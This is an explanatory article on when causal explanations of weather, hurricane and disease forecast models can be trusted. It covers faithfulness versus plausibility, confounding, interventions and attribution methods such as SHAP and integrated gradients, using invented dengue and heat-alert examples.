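# Causal explanations of model forecasts in climate and public health, and when they can be trusted

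## What it means to explain a forecast

A forecasting model uses past and present data to predict, for example, where a hurricane will come ashore, how warm next month will be, or how many dengue cases a city's clinics will report. An explanation of the forecast is an account of why the model made that prediction rather than another. It may be a list of scores, one for each input to the model. It may also be a causal narrative, a story of connected causes and effects, such as "warm water fed the storm, so it will strengthen."

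Some of the most accurate forecasts now come without an explanation. In early October 2026, Hurricane Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while a neural network from Google DeepMind predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry said of such models, and the same was true when they got one wrong.

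*Unlocking the black box*, an article from the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes two uses for explanations. They can expose faults, such as a model's reliance on a spurious correlation in its data, and they can give forecasters grounds for trusting a prediction on which lives depend. Geoscientists have been slow to adopt them. The article cites a review in which 25.5% of the field's research papers mentioned AI and only 6.1% mentioned explainable AI.

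### The models

The older way to forecast the weather is to simulate it. Forecasters first estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes this step, which is called data assimilation. A computer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how that state will change. For processes too small for the model's grid, such as cloud formation, modellers substitute approximate rules.

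Agencies still use simulations daily and are still building new versions. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF put an upgrade of its global simulation, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), into service (ECMWF, 2026). In November, the US National Weather Service introduced a new regional model for thunderstorms, flash floods and fire weather, according to CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026).

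A neural weather model learns from past weather instead of using the equations. Its developers train it on about forty years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, until it can predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at one moment. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input and repeats the step until it reaches the target day. It still depends on the simulations, though. ERA5 was produced with the 2016 version of the IFS, and the current ensemble version of ECMWF's neural model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts each forecast from the IFS's estimate of the atmosphere, according to ECMWF.

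ECMWF has run the AIFS operationally since February 2025, and that July it added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of both became operational with the IFS upgrade in May 2026. A related model that forecasts six weeks ahead was still experimental in December, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

ECMWF ran GraphCast, a neural model from Google DeepMind, alongside other outside models as an experiment, then stopped in May 2026. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, give three reasons: the IFS upgrade made GraphCast's forecasts worse, its developers had moved on to newer models, and national weather services now run their own neural models. One of these is the AIGFS, which engineers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) made by training GraphCast further on their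 own data. NOAA put it into operation in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's simulation does. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, found that it predicts the position of tropical cyclones more accurately five to six days ahead, but their strength somewhat less accurately. NOAA also runs a combined ensemble of 31 simulated and 31 neural forecasts, which outperforms either half alone on most measures, though not on hurricane strength.

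Hurricane forecasters also mix the two kinds. Since 2025 the US National Hurricane Center has used a Google DeepMind model alongside simulations, and human forecasters decide what to tell the public. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model's five-day errors in storm position were as much as 30% smaller than those of the Center's official forecast.

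Disease forecasters mostly work with smaller models. A statistical model might predict next month's cases from recent counts, the season and the weather, giving each a fixed weight. A tree-based model combines many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether more than 200 mm of rain fell two months ago. A transmission model is like a weather simulation, but its equations describe how infection passes from one person to the next. Public health agencies have long used both statistical and transmission models. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, began collecting influenza forecasts from outside teams in 2013.

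Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can forecast too. A user enters a question and perhaps some news articles, and the model outputs a number or a probability and, on request, an explanation. So far, people have used them this way mainly in research and forecasting tournaments.

### One forecast, four explanations

The following example is invented, figures included. A city's clinics have reported 200 cases this week of dengue, a viral disease that mosquitoes carry from person to person. A tree-based model predicts 450 cases for the week that falls four weeks from now. Its average forecast over past years is 180, so this one stands 270 above the average. An analyst runs a program that divides the 270 among the model's inputs:

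| Input | Contribution to the forecast (cases) |
|---|---|
| Dengue cases in the past four weeks | +120 |
| Clinics that filed their weekly returns late | +70 |
| Rainfall two months ago | +60 |
| Average temperature last month | +40 |
| Homes where inspectors found mosquito larvae | −20 |

These scores are attributions. An attribution gives the contribution of one input to one forecast, relative to a baseline, here the average forecast of 180. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribution from sensitivity, which is how much the forecast changes for a small change in one input. The model's sensitivity to rain would be the number of extra cases it predicts for one more millimetre. The attribution of +60 is rain's share of the gap between this forecast and the average one.

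The analyst then hands the table to a language model and asks for an explanation that the mayor can read. The result is a causal narrative:

> Heavy rain two months ago left water standing in yards and gutters, and mosquitoes bred in it. A warm month then helped the virus spread. Clinics are now so busy that their paperwork is late, and weekly cases will more than double within four weeks.

Meanwhile a colleague has given the health department's bulletin and some local news to another language model and asked it for a forecast of its own. It also arrives at 450, and it states its reasons:

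> Cases have risen for three weeks running. The rains were heavy, which favours mosquitoes, and the newspaper reports full wards at two hospitals. I expect about 450 cases.

A transmission model gives 450 as well, and its account is mechanistic, meaning that it follows the steps by which the model's equations produce the number:

> About 200 people a week are falling ill. At the present temperature and number of mosquitoes, each case leads to 1.5 new infections in about two weeks. Four weeks is enough time for two such rounds, so the forecast is 200 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 450 cases a week. If it were two degrees cooler, each case would lead to 1.2 new infections and the forecast would be 288.

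The narrative for the mayor is the easiest of the four to read, but it departs from its source in two places. The table includes rainfall but not standing water or breeding, which the language model added from general knowledge. The narrative also omits the larvae count, the only input that lowered the forecast. Inspectors had found fewer larvae than usual, which fits poorly with a story about mosquitoes breeding in gutters.

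Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, make the case for stories all the same. They distinguish a description, which recites the inputs and their scores in sentences, from a narrative, which relates the inputs to one another and to the outcome. Their example is a loan applicant. The description runs through five scores in order of size. In the narrative, the size of the loan pushes towards a verdict of bad credit risk, the applicant's age of 22 pulls the other way as "the strongest counterweight", and three smaller factors settle the matter in the applicant's favour. (The caption above the example calls it a high-risk prediction, while both texts give the verdict as good. Signs are easy to lose on the way from scores to words.)

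On their account, a text is a narrative if it has four properties: continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, fluency and a varied vocabulary. These are all properties of the text itself, so a story could have all four and still name inputs that the model did not use.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation identifies what drove the model's forecast. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. The invented city includes an example of each without the other.

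The forecasting language model cited heavy rain, which sounds plausible to anyone who knows a little about dengue. Suppose the colleague deletes every mention of rain from the bulletin and asks again, and the answer is still 450. The rain then had no part in the forecast, though it made the explanation convincing. Suppose the colleague then restores the rain and deletes the newspaper's report of full wards, and the answer drops to 260, so the forecast depended on that report.

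The sentence "The forecast is higher because many clinics filed their returns late" is faithful to the model, though an epidemiologist would probably reject it as a mistake. When the analyst sets late returns to their usual level and reruns the tree-based model, the forecast falls from 450 to 380. In past years, clinics fell behind on paperwork when their waiting rooms were full, and the model learned that pattern.

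Expert judgement is an unreliable test of faithfulness. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can match what a scientist already believes without reflecting how the model reaches its output, and that experts may disagree about what looks physically reasonable. Some researchers use "faithful" in a different sense, for a text that agrees with the attribution scores behind it, as in a testing framework that Cedro and Martens describe. A text can be faithful in this sense even if the scores misrepresent the model.

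### What drives the forecast and what drives the event

A driver of the forecast is an input or internal state whose change would change what the model predicts, while a driver of the event is a factor in the world whose change would change what happens. Late paperwork drives the forecast but not the outbreak. If the mayor ordered every clinic to file on time, the prediction would fall by 70 cases and the outbreak would continue as before. A factor can also drive the event without directly driving the forecast. Suppose a new strain of the virus, to which few residents are immune, has reached the city. It may be driving the outbreak, but a model with no data on strains cannot respond to it directly.

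ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade of its forecasting system, the IFS, provides an example. Before the switch, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared GraphCast forecasts started from the new IFS's estimates of the atmosphere with forecasts started from the old IFS's estimates, over two months of early 2026. With the new estimates, GraphCast's six-day forecasts tended to be colder over northeastern Europe and Russia, and their errors there grew. The team tentatively attributes this to the upgrade's different treatment of sea ice. The actual weather was the same in both cases; only the description of it given to the model had changed. The same change had little effect on forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a neural model from Huawei, so what counts as a driver of the forecast depends on the model.

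### Where an explanation comes from

The attribution table and the mayor's story are post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate step produced them after the trained model had made its forecast. The forecasting language model's reasons are also post hoc if it gave the number first and the reasons only when asked, even though the same network produced the number and the reasons. If it writes out its reasons before giving the number, the case is less clear, because the forecast may partly depend on them.

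A trained explanation comes from a model that its developers trained to explain its own outputs or internal states. For instance, they might reward a language model for citing rainfall only when removing the rainfall data from its input would change its answer. An ordinary language model has not had this training, however fluently it writes about dengue.

Other models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. In a linear regression the weights are the explanation, and a reader can follow every question in a small decision tree. The invented transmission model comes close, since its 1.5 is a quantity in the equations and anyone can redo the multiplication. Higgs and colleagues use "interpretability" for this direct kind of understanding and "explainability" for the approximate kind that post hoc methods give, though they note that the field has never settled on either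 term. Even a readable type of model can become too large to understand, as when a tree-based model contains hundreds of trees. Higgs and colleagues also say that a full weather simulation is arguably as opaque as a neural network, even though its builders wrote down the equations.

### Three links

Suppose the mayor reads the story about the rain and sends crews to empty water containers. That decision relies on a chain of three links.

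1. Words to explanation: the story has to match the scores behind it, with the right signs and sizes, and without causes that the scores do not contain.
2. Explanation to model: the scores have to pick out the inputs that really moved the forecast. This is faithfulness.
3. Model to world: the inputs that moved the forecast have to correspond to things that move the disease.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. When a forecasting model generates its own explanation, there are no scores in between, so the words have to match the model directly. Not everyone needs all three links. An analyst looking for faults in the model doesn't need the explanation to match the world, and would find it useful to learn about the late paperwork. A hospital manager who only wants to know how many beds to prepare needs an accurate forecast but no explanation. The mayor is trying to change what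 happens, so all three links have to hold.

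## Why a true account of the model can be false of the world

A mayor who sends crews to empty water containers is assuming that what causes the model's forecast also causes the outcome in the world. That assumption can be wrong even when every forecast is correct and the explanation describes the model exactly. A second invented city, this one with dangerous summers, illustrates how this can happen.

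### A perfect forecast with the wrong sign

On any day in this city, the heat severity S is either 1 (dangerous) or 0 (mild). The health department issues a heat alert, A = 1, on exactly the days when S is 1. Dangerous heat adds 60 hospital admissions. The alert prevents 20, because people stay indoors and check on their neighbours. The true rule is therefore:

admissions = 100 + 60S − 20A

A forecasting model has no data on S, and its only input is A. In its training data, days without an alert have 100 admissions and days with one have 100 + 60 − 20 = 140. It learns:

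forecast = 100 + 40A

This forecast gives the exact number of patients every day. An analyst measures the alert's contribution against a baseline of "no alert" and gets +40. That answer is faithful to the model, since changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output by exactly 40. But it has the wrong sign as a claim about the city, where the alert reduces the number of patients.

Suppose an official reads the +40, concludes that alerts increase hospital admissions, and cancels the next alert on a severe day. The model predicts 100 admissions, but 160 patients arrive.

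| Day | Forecast | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, no alert | 100 | 100 |
| Severe, alert | 140 | 140 |
| Severe, alert cancelled | 100 | 160 |
| Mild, alert issued anyway | 140 | 80 |

Checking past forecasts could not have revealed the error, because the city's records contain only the first two kinds of day. Adding S to the model's inputs would not be enough either, because S and A are always equal in the records. This means that 100 + 40A, 100 + 40S and the true rule all fit the records perfectly, as does any other pair of weights that sum to 40.

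### Confounding and intervention

Heat severity is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause (the alert) and the outcome (admissions). Alert days have 40 more admissions than other days because the heat that always accompanies an alert adds 60, while the alert itself prevents 20.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. When the official cancels the alert, heat no longer determines whether there is an alert, but it still sends people to hospital. We can observe how many admissions there are on days without an alert, but asking how many there would be if we cancelled the alert is a question about intervention. Statisticians write the first quantity as E[Y | A = 0] and the second as E[Y | do(A = 0)], where E means the average, Y is the number of admissions and A = 0 means no alert.

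A prediction can also mislead when it infers a cause from its effect. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who estimates from students' grades how many hours they studied. The estimate may be good, but raising a student's grade will not change the hours they studied. The dengue model likewise infers a cause from its effect when it relies on late paperwork.

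### The argument of Oh and Jin

It is tempting to treat the heat-alert model as a mishap that more accurate models or more faithful explanations would prevent. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that neither would. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Reliability checks the model's predictions against outcomes in the world.
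2. Faithfulness checks the explanation against the model.
3. Two models can make identical predictions by different internal means, only one of which matches how the world works.
4. Both models then score the same for reliability, and an accurate explanation of each scores the same for faithfulness.
5. Credentials that would be just as good if a claim were false cannot justify the claim.

Perfect reliability and perfect faithfulness together therefore cannot justify a claim about the phenomenon's causal, mechanistic or counterfactual structure. Such a claim also needs a premise about the world from another source.

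A faithful explanation is, almost by definition, one that describes the model accurately. Adding detail, such as a map of the circuits inside a network, gives more information only about the network. Researchers sometimes check an explanation against experts' annotations of what matters, but Oh and Jin argue that this tests the explanation only if the model already tracks the phenomenon.

The premise about reliability is more open to challenge, because it depends on what the test data contain. If the data included severe days on which someone had cancelled the alert, an ordinary accuracy check would show the model failing. Oh and Jin would answer that choosing which manipulation to try already takes some knowledge of the phenomenon. That seems right, but the practical lesson is still less bleak, because accuracy on data from the right interventions can settle the causes that passively collected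 data leave undetermined.

The argument depends most on the idea that models that work differently can make the same predictions. Oh and Jin support it with a study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Some of the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels for left and right on the film. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped identify the source. At new hospitals, where the source no longer indicated the diagnosis, the networks' performance fell by about half.

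Wider testing caught the markers, but it would not catch everything. How patients were positioned for the X-ray was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If such a feature accompanied the disease in every population researchers could test, a network that used posture and a network that used the lungs would get the same results in every test. Researchers could tell them apart only with a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would have to create that case deliberately or find a ward that positions everyone alike. The severe day without an alert is the same sort of missing case.

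Oh and Jin also imagine a model that agrees with the world on every possible input but reaches its answers by steps unlike the world's. This case is less troubling for people who act on forecasts. If a model took both heat and alerts as inputs and was right about every combination, including those that only an intervention would produce, it would be right about the cancelled alert. The official would still need to know whether cancelling the alert changed any other input. An explanation of such a model could mislead a scientist about mechanism without misleading the official about effects. Real forecasting models have not been shown to be right about every combination, so the missing cases remain the practical problem.

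Accuracy across varied settings can support a causal reading without proving it. If a model stays accurate in twenty cities with different climates and different rules for issuing alerts, a causal reading becomes more credible, because many spurious patterns should have failed in at least one of those cities. But this inference depends on knowing that the cities differ in ways that matter, which can't be learned from the accuracy score.

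### What the explanation is still good for

Oh and Jin still see a use for such explanations. They distinguish "how-actually" claims, which describe how a phenomenon works, from "how-possibly" claims, which offer a possible account worth investigating. A faithful explanation of a reliable model can supply such a possible account, provided it fits prior theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or can be tested. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, also defend using explanations in science when researchers embed them suitably in the research process.

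The public health review *Whole-genome sequencing-driven source tracing of foodborne diseases* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that infer from a bacterium's genes which animal or food it came from. In one set of *Salmonella* models, 40 of the 50 most predictive features were genes carried on mobile pieces of DNA. Those genes might help the bacteria live in a particular animal. They might also score highly because of uneven sampling, or because bacteria inherit them together with the genes that do help. Song and colleagues therefore treat a high-scoring gene of unknown function as a candidate for laboratory testing.

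Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more hopeful about learning from the model itself. They argue that although single weights in a neural network usually correspond to nothing in the world, the model as a whole can represent patterns in the data, and suitable methods can recover those patterns and estimate their uncertainty. In the invented city, for example, it is true that alert days have 40 more admissions. But they say that without further assumptions these methods reveal only associations, so they disagree with Oh and Jin less than it first appears. They also observe that researchers often imply that what they found in a model extends to the world, as also happens in studies of disease forecasts.

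### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a model with this fault was a strong candidate for a clinical trial. A large project was testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

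Another method, less accurate but readable, learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a talk, *Transparent ML*, that asthmatics often seek care sooner. Sending asthmatics home because of the prediction would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

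The project's researchers reasoned that the neural networks must also have learned that asthma lowered risk. They could correct this, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks had learned that they could not see. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the networks might have rated pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

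Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a model that was both readable and accurate. It gives each input its own risk curve, adds a few terms for pairs of inputs, and sums them all. They trained it on 9,847 patients, with 46 facts about each, and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the earlier project had not recognised. An expert could fix the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. The team advised investigating the other two patterns before changing them.

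This model needs no post hoc explanation because its curves can be read directly. The asthma term accurately shows how the model treats asthma, but it is wrong about what asthma does to a patient. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the general point that a readable model simplifies the world, much as a post hoc explanation simplifies a model. People could notice the problem because the model was readable and they already knew from medicine that asthma is dangerous.

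Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the other curves as causes. If someone added or removed an input and retrained the model, some of the remaining curves would change. The curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Retirement might explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model.

### Evidence that would justify the step

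An experiment would give the most direct evidence. If the health department tossed a coin on each severe day and issued an alert only on heads, it would count 140 admissions on days with an alert and 160 on days without, and the difference would show the alert's effect of −20. Officials can seldom do this, because withholding warnings puts people in danger. Caruana likewise says that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical. A review, *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems*, lists 23 studies of changes in health after heat alerts or warning systems, only one of which had an experimental design.

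A natural experiment uses variation that researchers did not arrange. Weather forecasts are imperfect, so some days get an alert while other, equally hot days do not. *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality* (2018) compared such days in 20 US cities and found that alerts brought no overall reduction in deaths, with Philadelphia the exception. Weinberger, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a similar method for people aged 65 and over in 2,817 counties, matching 92,029 alert days with non-alert days in the same county and month that had a similar heat index. Deaths were no lower on alert days (the ratio was 1.005, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.997 to 1.013), and hospital admissions for heat stroke were 9.4% higher.

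In the invented city, comparing equally hot days changes the result from +40 to −20. The real result is harder to interpret. Weinberger and colleagues suggest that alerts may prompt more people to seek care, in which case some of the extra admissions are a benefit. Alternatively, the matching may not have removed all the confounding. Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues (2026) faced the same ambiguity in *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*, which studied 443,106 emergency visits in San Diego County. After they adjusted for temperature, season and place, heat-related visits were still 21.8% higher on days with a heat advisory. They say their design cannot separate an effect of the alert from conditions that forecasters knew about but the day's maximum temperature does not capture.

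When a policy changes, researchers can also use a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in a group the policy affects with the change over the same period in a group it does not. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Luque-García and colleagues describe two such studies. One linked Montreal's 2004 heat plan to fewer deaths on hot days, but it evaluated the whole plan, so it does not isolate the effect of the alert. The other linked New York's lower alert threshold, introduced in 2008, to fewer hospital admissions for heat illness among older people.

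Without an experiment of either kind, researchers can state their assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Zhao and Hastie show when an explanation of an opaque model then coincides with a causal effect. Their example is the partial dependence plot. To draw one, an analyst sets one input to a chosen value x in every past record, leaves the other inputs C as they were, and averages the model's predictions. The calculation has the same form as a formula for the effect of an intervention:

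E[Y | do(X = x)] = the average of E[Y | X = x, C = c] over all values c of the other inputs

An account of how the model responds to an input X matches X's effect in the world only if the model predicts well, none of the other inputs is an effect of X, and the other inputs together block every "back-door path", a route through which a common cause could link X to the outcome. Checking the last two conditions requires a causal graph, which has to come from knowledge of the subject.

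Suppose one day in ten in the invented city is severe. Under the true rule, issuing alerts every day would give an average of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 140 = 86 admissions, and never issuing them would give 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 160 = 106. The difference is −20, which is the true effect of an alert. But the calculation uses mild days with an alert and severe days without one, and the records contain neither, so even someone with a correct graph couldn't estimate the effect from the records alone.

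Zhao and Hastie tried the method on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices appeared not to respond to air pollution until it was fairly high, and then they dropped. Zhao and Hastie wrote out their assumptions but still left open whether pollution caused the drop or whether it came from remaining confounding. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) uses a stated causal model differently, to show how a model's output changes when one input changes and the others respond as they would in the world. This avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs, but the plot still describes the model's output.

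Another approach is to build the causal assumptions into the forecasting model, so that it can represent only relationships of the right form. Oh and Jin accept that explanations of such a model can describe the world, but they point out that the modeller supplied the causal structure, so the explanation did not discover it. The structure also constrains only what the modeller specified. A model required to calculate infections from mosquitoes, and mosquitoes from rainfall, may still compute each step in a way that doesn't match the real process.

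Known physics is also an outside premise, and it is unusually well supported because the laws of motion and the conservation of energy have survived tests in which experimenters changed the conditions themselves. This gives forecasters some reason to believe a weather simulation rerun with a colder sea, though less reason where the simulation relies on approximate rules for clouds. Researchers can also compare the sensitivities that a neural weather model has learned with known physics.

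### Changing the outcome or preparing for it

Someone who only wants to prepare for an event doesn't need most of this evidence. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one deciding whether to take an umbrella after seeing clouds. The first needs to know whether the dance causes rain, while the second needs only a good forecast.

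They express the difference in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action at a given outcome. An umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so estimating this term requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so for an umbrella this second term is zero. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero, and the value of the dance depends entirely on its effect on the rain.

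A hospital manager in the heat-alert city has an umbrella problem, in which an accurate forecast is enough to make the decision. Calling in staff for 140 patients whenever there is an alert will be right every time, even though the model has the alert's effect backwards. The official who decides whether to issue the alert has a rain-dance problem and needs to know what the alert actually causes, which is a reduction of 20 patients.

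Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. Hip and knee replacements take months to benefit patients, so they are futile for those who die soon afterwards. The team used insurance records from before the operation to predict which US Medicare patients would die between one and twelve months after it. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them, which would have made the question partly causal. In their simulation, operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest tenth avoided 10,512 futile operations a year, but also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

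Even preparation depends on one causal assumption, that whatever made the forecast accurate will continue. If the city changes its rule for issuing alerts, the manager's staffing plan will fail too. The faithful explanation is useful despite being wrong about the city, because the manager can learn from it that the forecast depends on alerts and watch for a change to that rule.

In the seminar *Prediction under interventions*, van Geloven (2024) said that clinical prediction models "seldom have a pure predictive purpose", since doctors use them to choose treatments. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problems "causal blind spots".

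Checking a model's accuracy after it enters use may not reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that some models that harm patients still distinguish well between those who do badly and those who do not. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do badly and the prediction looks correct. The pneumonia model's error would have become visible, but only after more of the asthmatic patients sent home had died than it predicted.

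## How a forecast is divided among its inputs

The dengue table divided 270 extra cases among five inputs. One way to get each input's score is to reset that input alone to its usual level, rerun the model and record how far the forecast falls. For the late clinic returns, the drop matched the score in the table. The method fails when inputs act together, as rain and warmth do for mosquitoes.

Take another invented model, where r is rainfall in hundreds of millimetres and w is the number of warm weeks:

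forecast = 10 × r² × w

After 200 mm of rain and three warm weeks, the model predicts 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 cases. With no rain or no warm weeks, it predicts 0. Removing either input therefore lowers the forecast by 120, and the two drops add up to 240. To divide the 120 cases between rain and warmth, a method needs a rule for sharing their joint effect, and the common methods use different rules.

### Gradients and zero baselines

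The gradient, also called saliency, doesn't divide the forecast at all. It is the model's sensitivity to each input:

Aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the forecast, xᵢ is one input and Aᵢ is that input's score. In the example, the gradient is 20rw = 120 for rain and 10r² = 40 for warm weeks. At a rate of 120 cases per 100 mm, another 10 mm of rain would add about 12 cases. The rate holds only near the current inputs, so another 100 mm would add 150 cases rather than 120.

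Software for neural networks computes the gradient for every input in a single backward pass. Higgs and colleagues point out that meteorologists already use the same quantity under another name. They derive an adjoint from the equations of a weather simulation to compute the sensitivity of one forecast quantity to every input. The gradient is useful to a forecaster who wants to know where a small change in today's atmosphere would most alter the forecast. But it can badly understate the influence of an input whose effect has levelled off. If a model's forecast of cases stops rising once rainfall passes 300 mm, the gradient at 400 mm is zero, even though the model would predict far fewer cases in a dry month.

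Multiplying each gradient by the value of the input turns a sensitivity into an attribution:

Aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model such as 3r + 5w, this "input times gradient" gives the exact contributions, 3r and 5w. For a curved model, it extends today's slope in a straight line back to zero, which can be very inaccurate. In the example, it gives 240 for rain and 120 for warmth, which add up to three times the forecast. The method also has a hidden baseline of zero, whose meaning depends on how the modeller prepared the data. Zero is freezing point if the inputs are raw temperatures in Celsius, but an average day if they are standardised departures from the average.

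Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the forecast and works backwards through a neural network. At each layer it passes a neuron's share of the forecast, its "relevance", to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. One common version is the ε-rule:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [zⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ zⱼₖ)] × Rₖ

Here zⱼₖ is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and ε is a small number that prevents division by values near zero. The total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer, so the inputs' scores add up to roughly the forecast. An analyst can use these scores to see which inputs the network relied on and whether each raised or lowered the forecast.

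The choice of rule can greatly change the explanation. Suppose a network has learned the true rule of the heat-alert city. On a severe day, its last neuron adds 60 admissions for the heat and subtracts 20 for the alert, giving 40 above the usual 100. With a tiny ε, the ε-rule returns +60 for heat and −20 for the alert. The α1β0 rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, so heat gets +40 and the alert gets 0. The γ-rule gives positive contributions extra weight and, with γ = 1, returns +48 and −8. Higgs and colleagues advise against α1β0 when a forecast can move in either direction. They think it was a natural choice for one team that estimated radar reflectivity, which is never negative, and cared most about where it was high.

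### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

With integrated gradients, the analyst chooses the baseline, written x′. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Along the path from a baseline of no rain and no warm weeks, the average gradient for rain is 40, so rain's score is 2 × 40 = 80. The average gradient for warm weeks is 13⅓, so their score is 3 × 13⅓ = 40. The scores add up to 120, the difference between this forecast and the baseline forecast. This property is called completeness. Levelling off is less of a problem here, because the path passes through the amounts of rain at which the forecast was still rising.

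Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the forecast when input i arrives:

Aᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. In the example, if rain is added first, it contributes nothing because there are no warm weeks yet, and warmth then contributes all 120 cases. If warmth is added first, rain contributes all 120. Averaging the two orders gives each input 60 cases.

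SHAP is the usual name for this approach and its software. An exact calculation generally has to consider every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so most versions approximate. TreeSHAP computes exact values efficiently for tree-based models. SHAP is widespread in Earth science. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists medical uses of SHAP and integrated gradients, including cancer prognosis and intensive care alerts.

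| Method | Rain | Warm weeks | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 120 per 100 mm | 40 per week | How fast does the forecast change if this input changes slightly? |
| Input times gradient | 240 | 120 | What would this input contribute if today's slope held all the way to zero? |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 80 | 40 | What does this input contribute if all inputs move steadily from the baseline together? |
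| Shapley values, zero baseline | 60 | 60 | What does this input add on average, over every order of adding the inputs? |

Dividing the 120 cases into 80 and 40 or into 60 and 60 is equally complete. The two divisions differ only in how they share the joint effect, and neither is the "right" one. The two methods are certain to agree only when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs. Removing the rain would lower the forecast by 120, which neither pair of scores shows.

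LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a linear regression to the results (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*). The regression's weights are the explanation, so LIME is closer to averaging the model's gradient over similar inputs than to dividing up the forecast.

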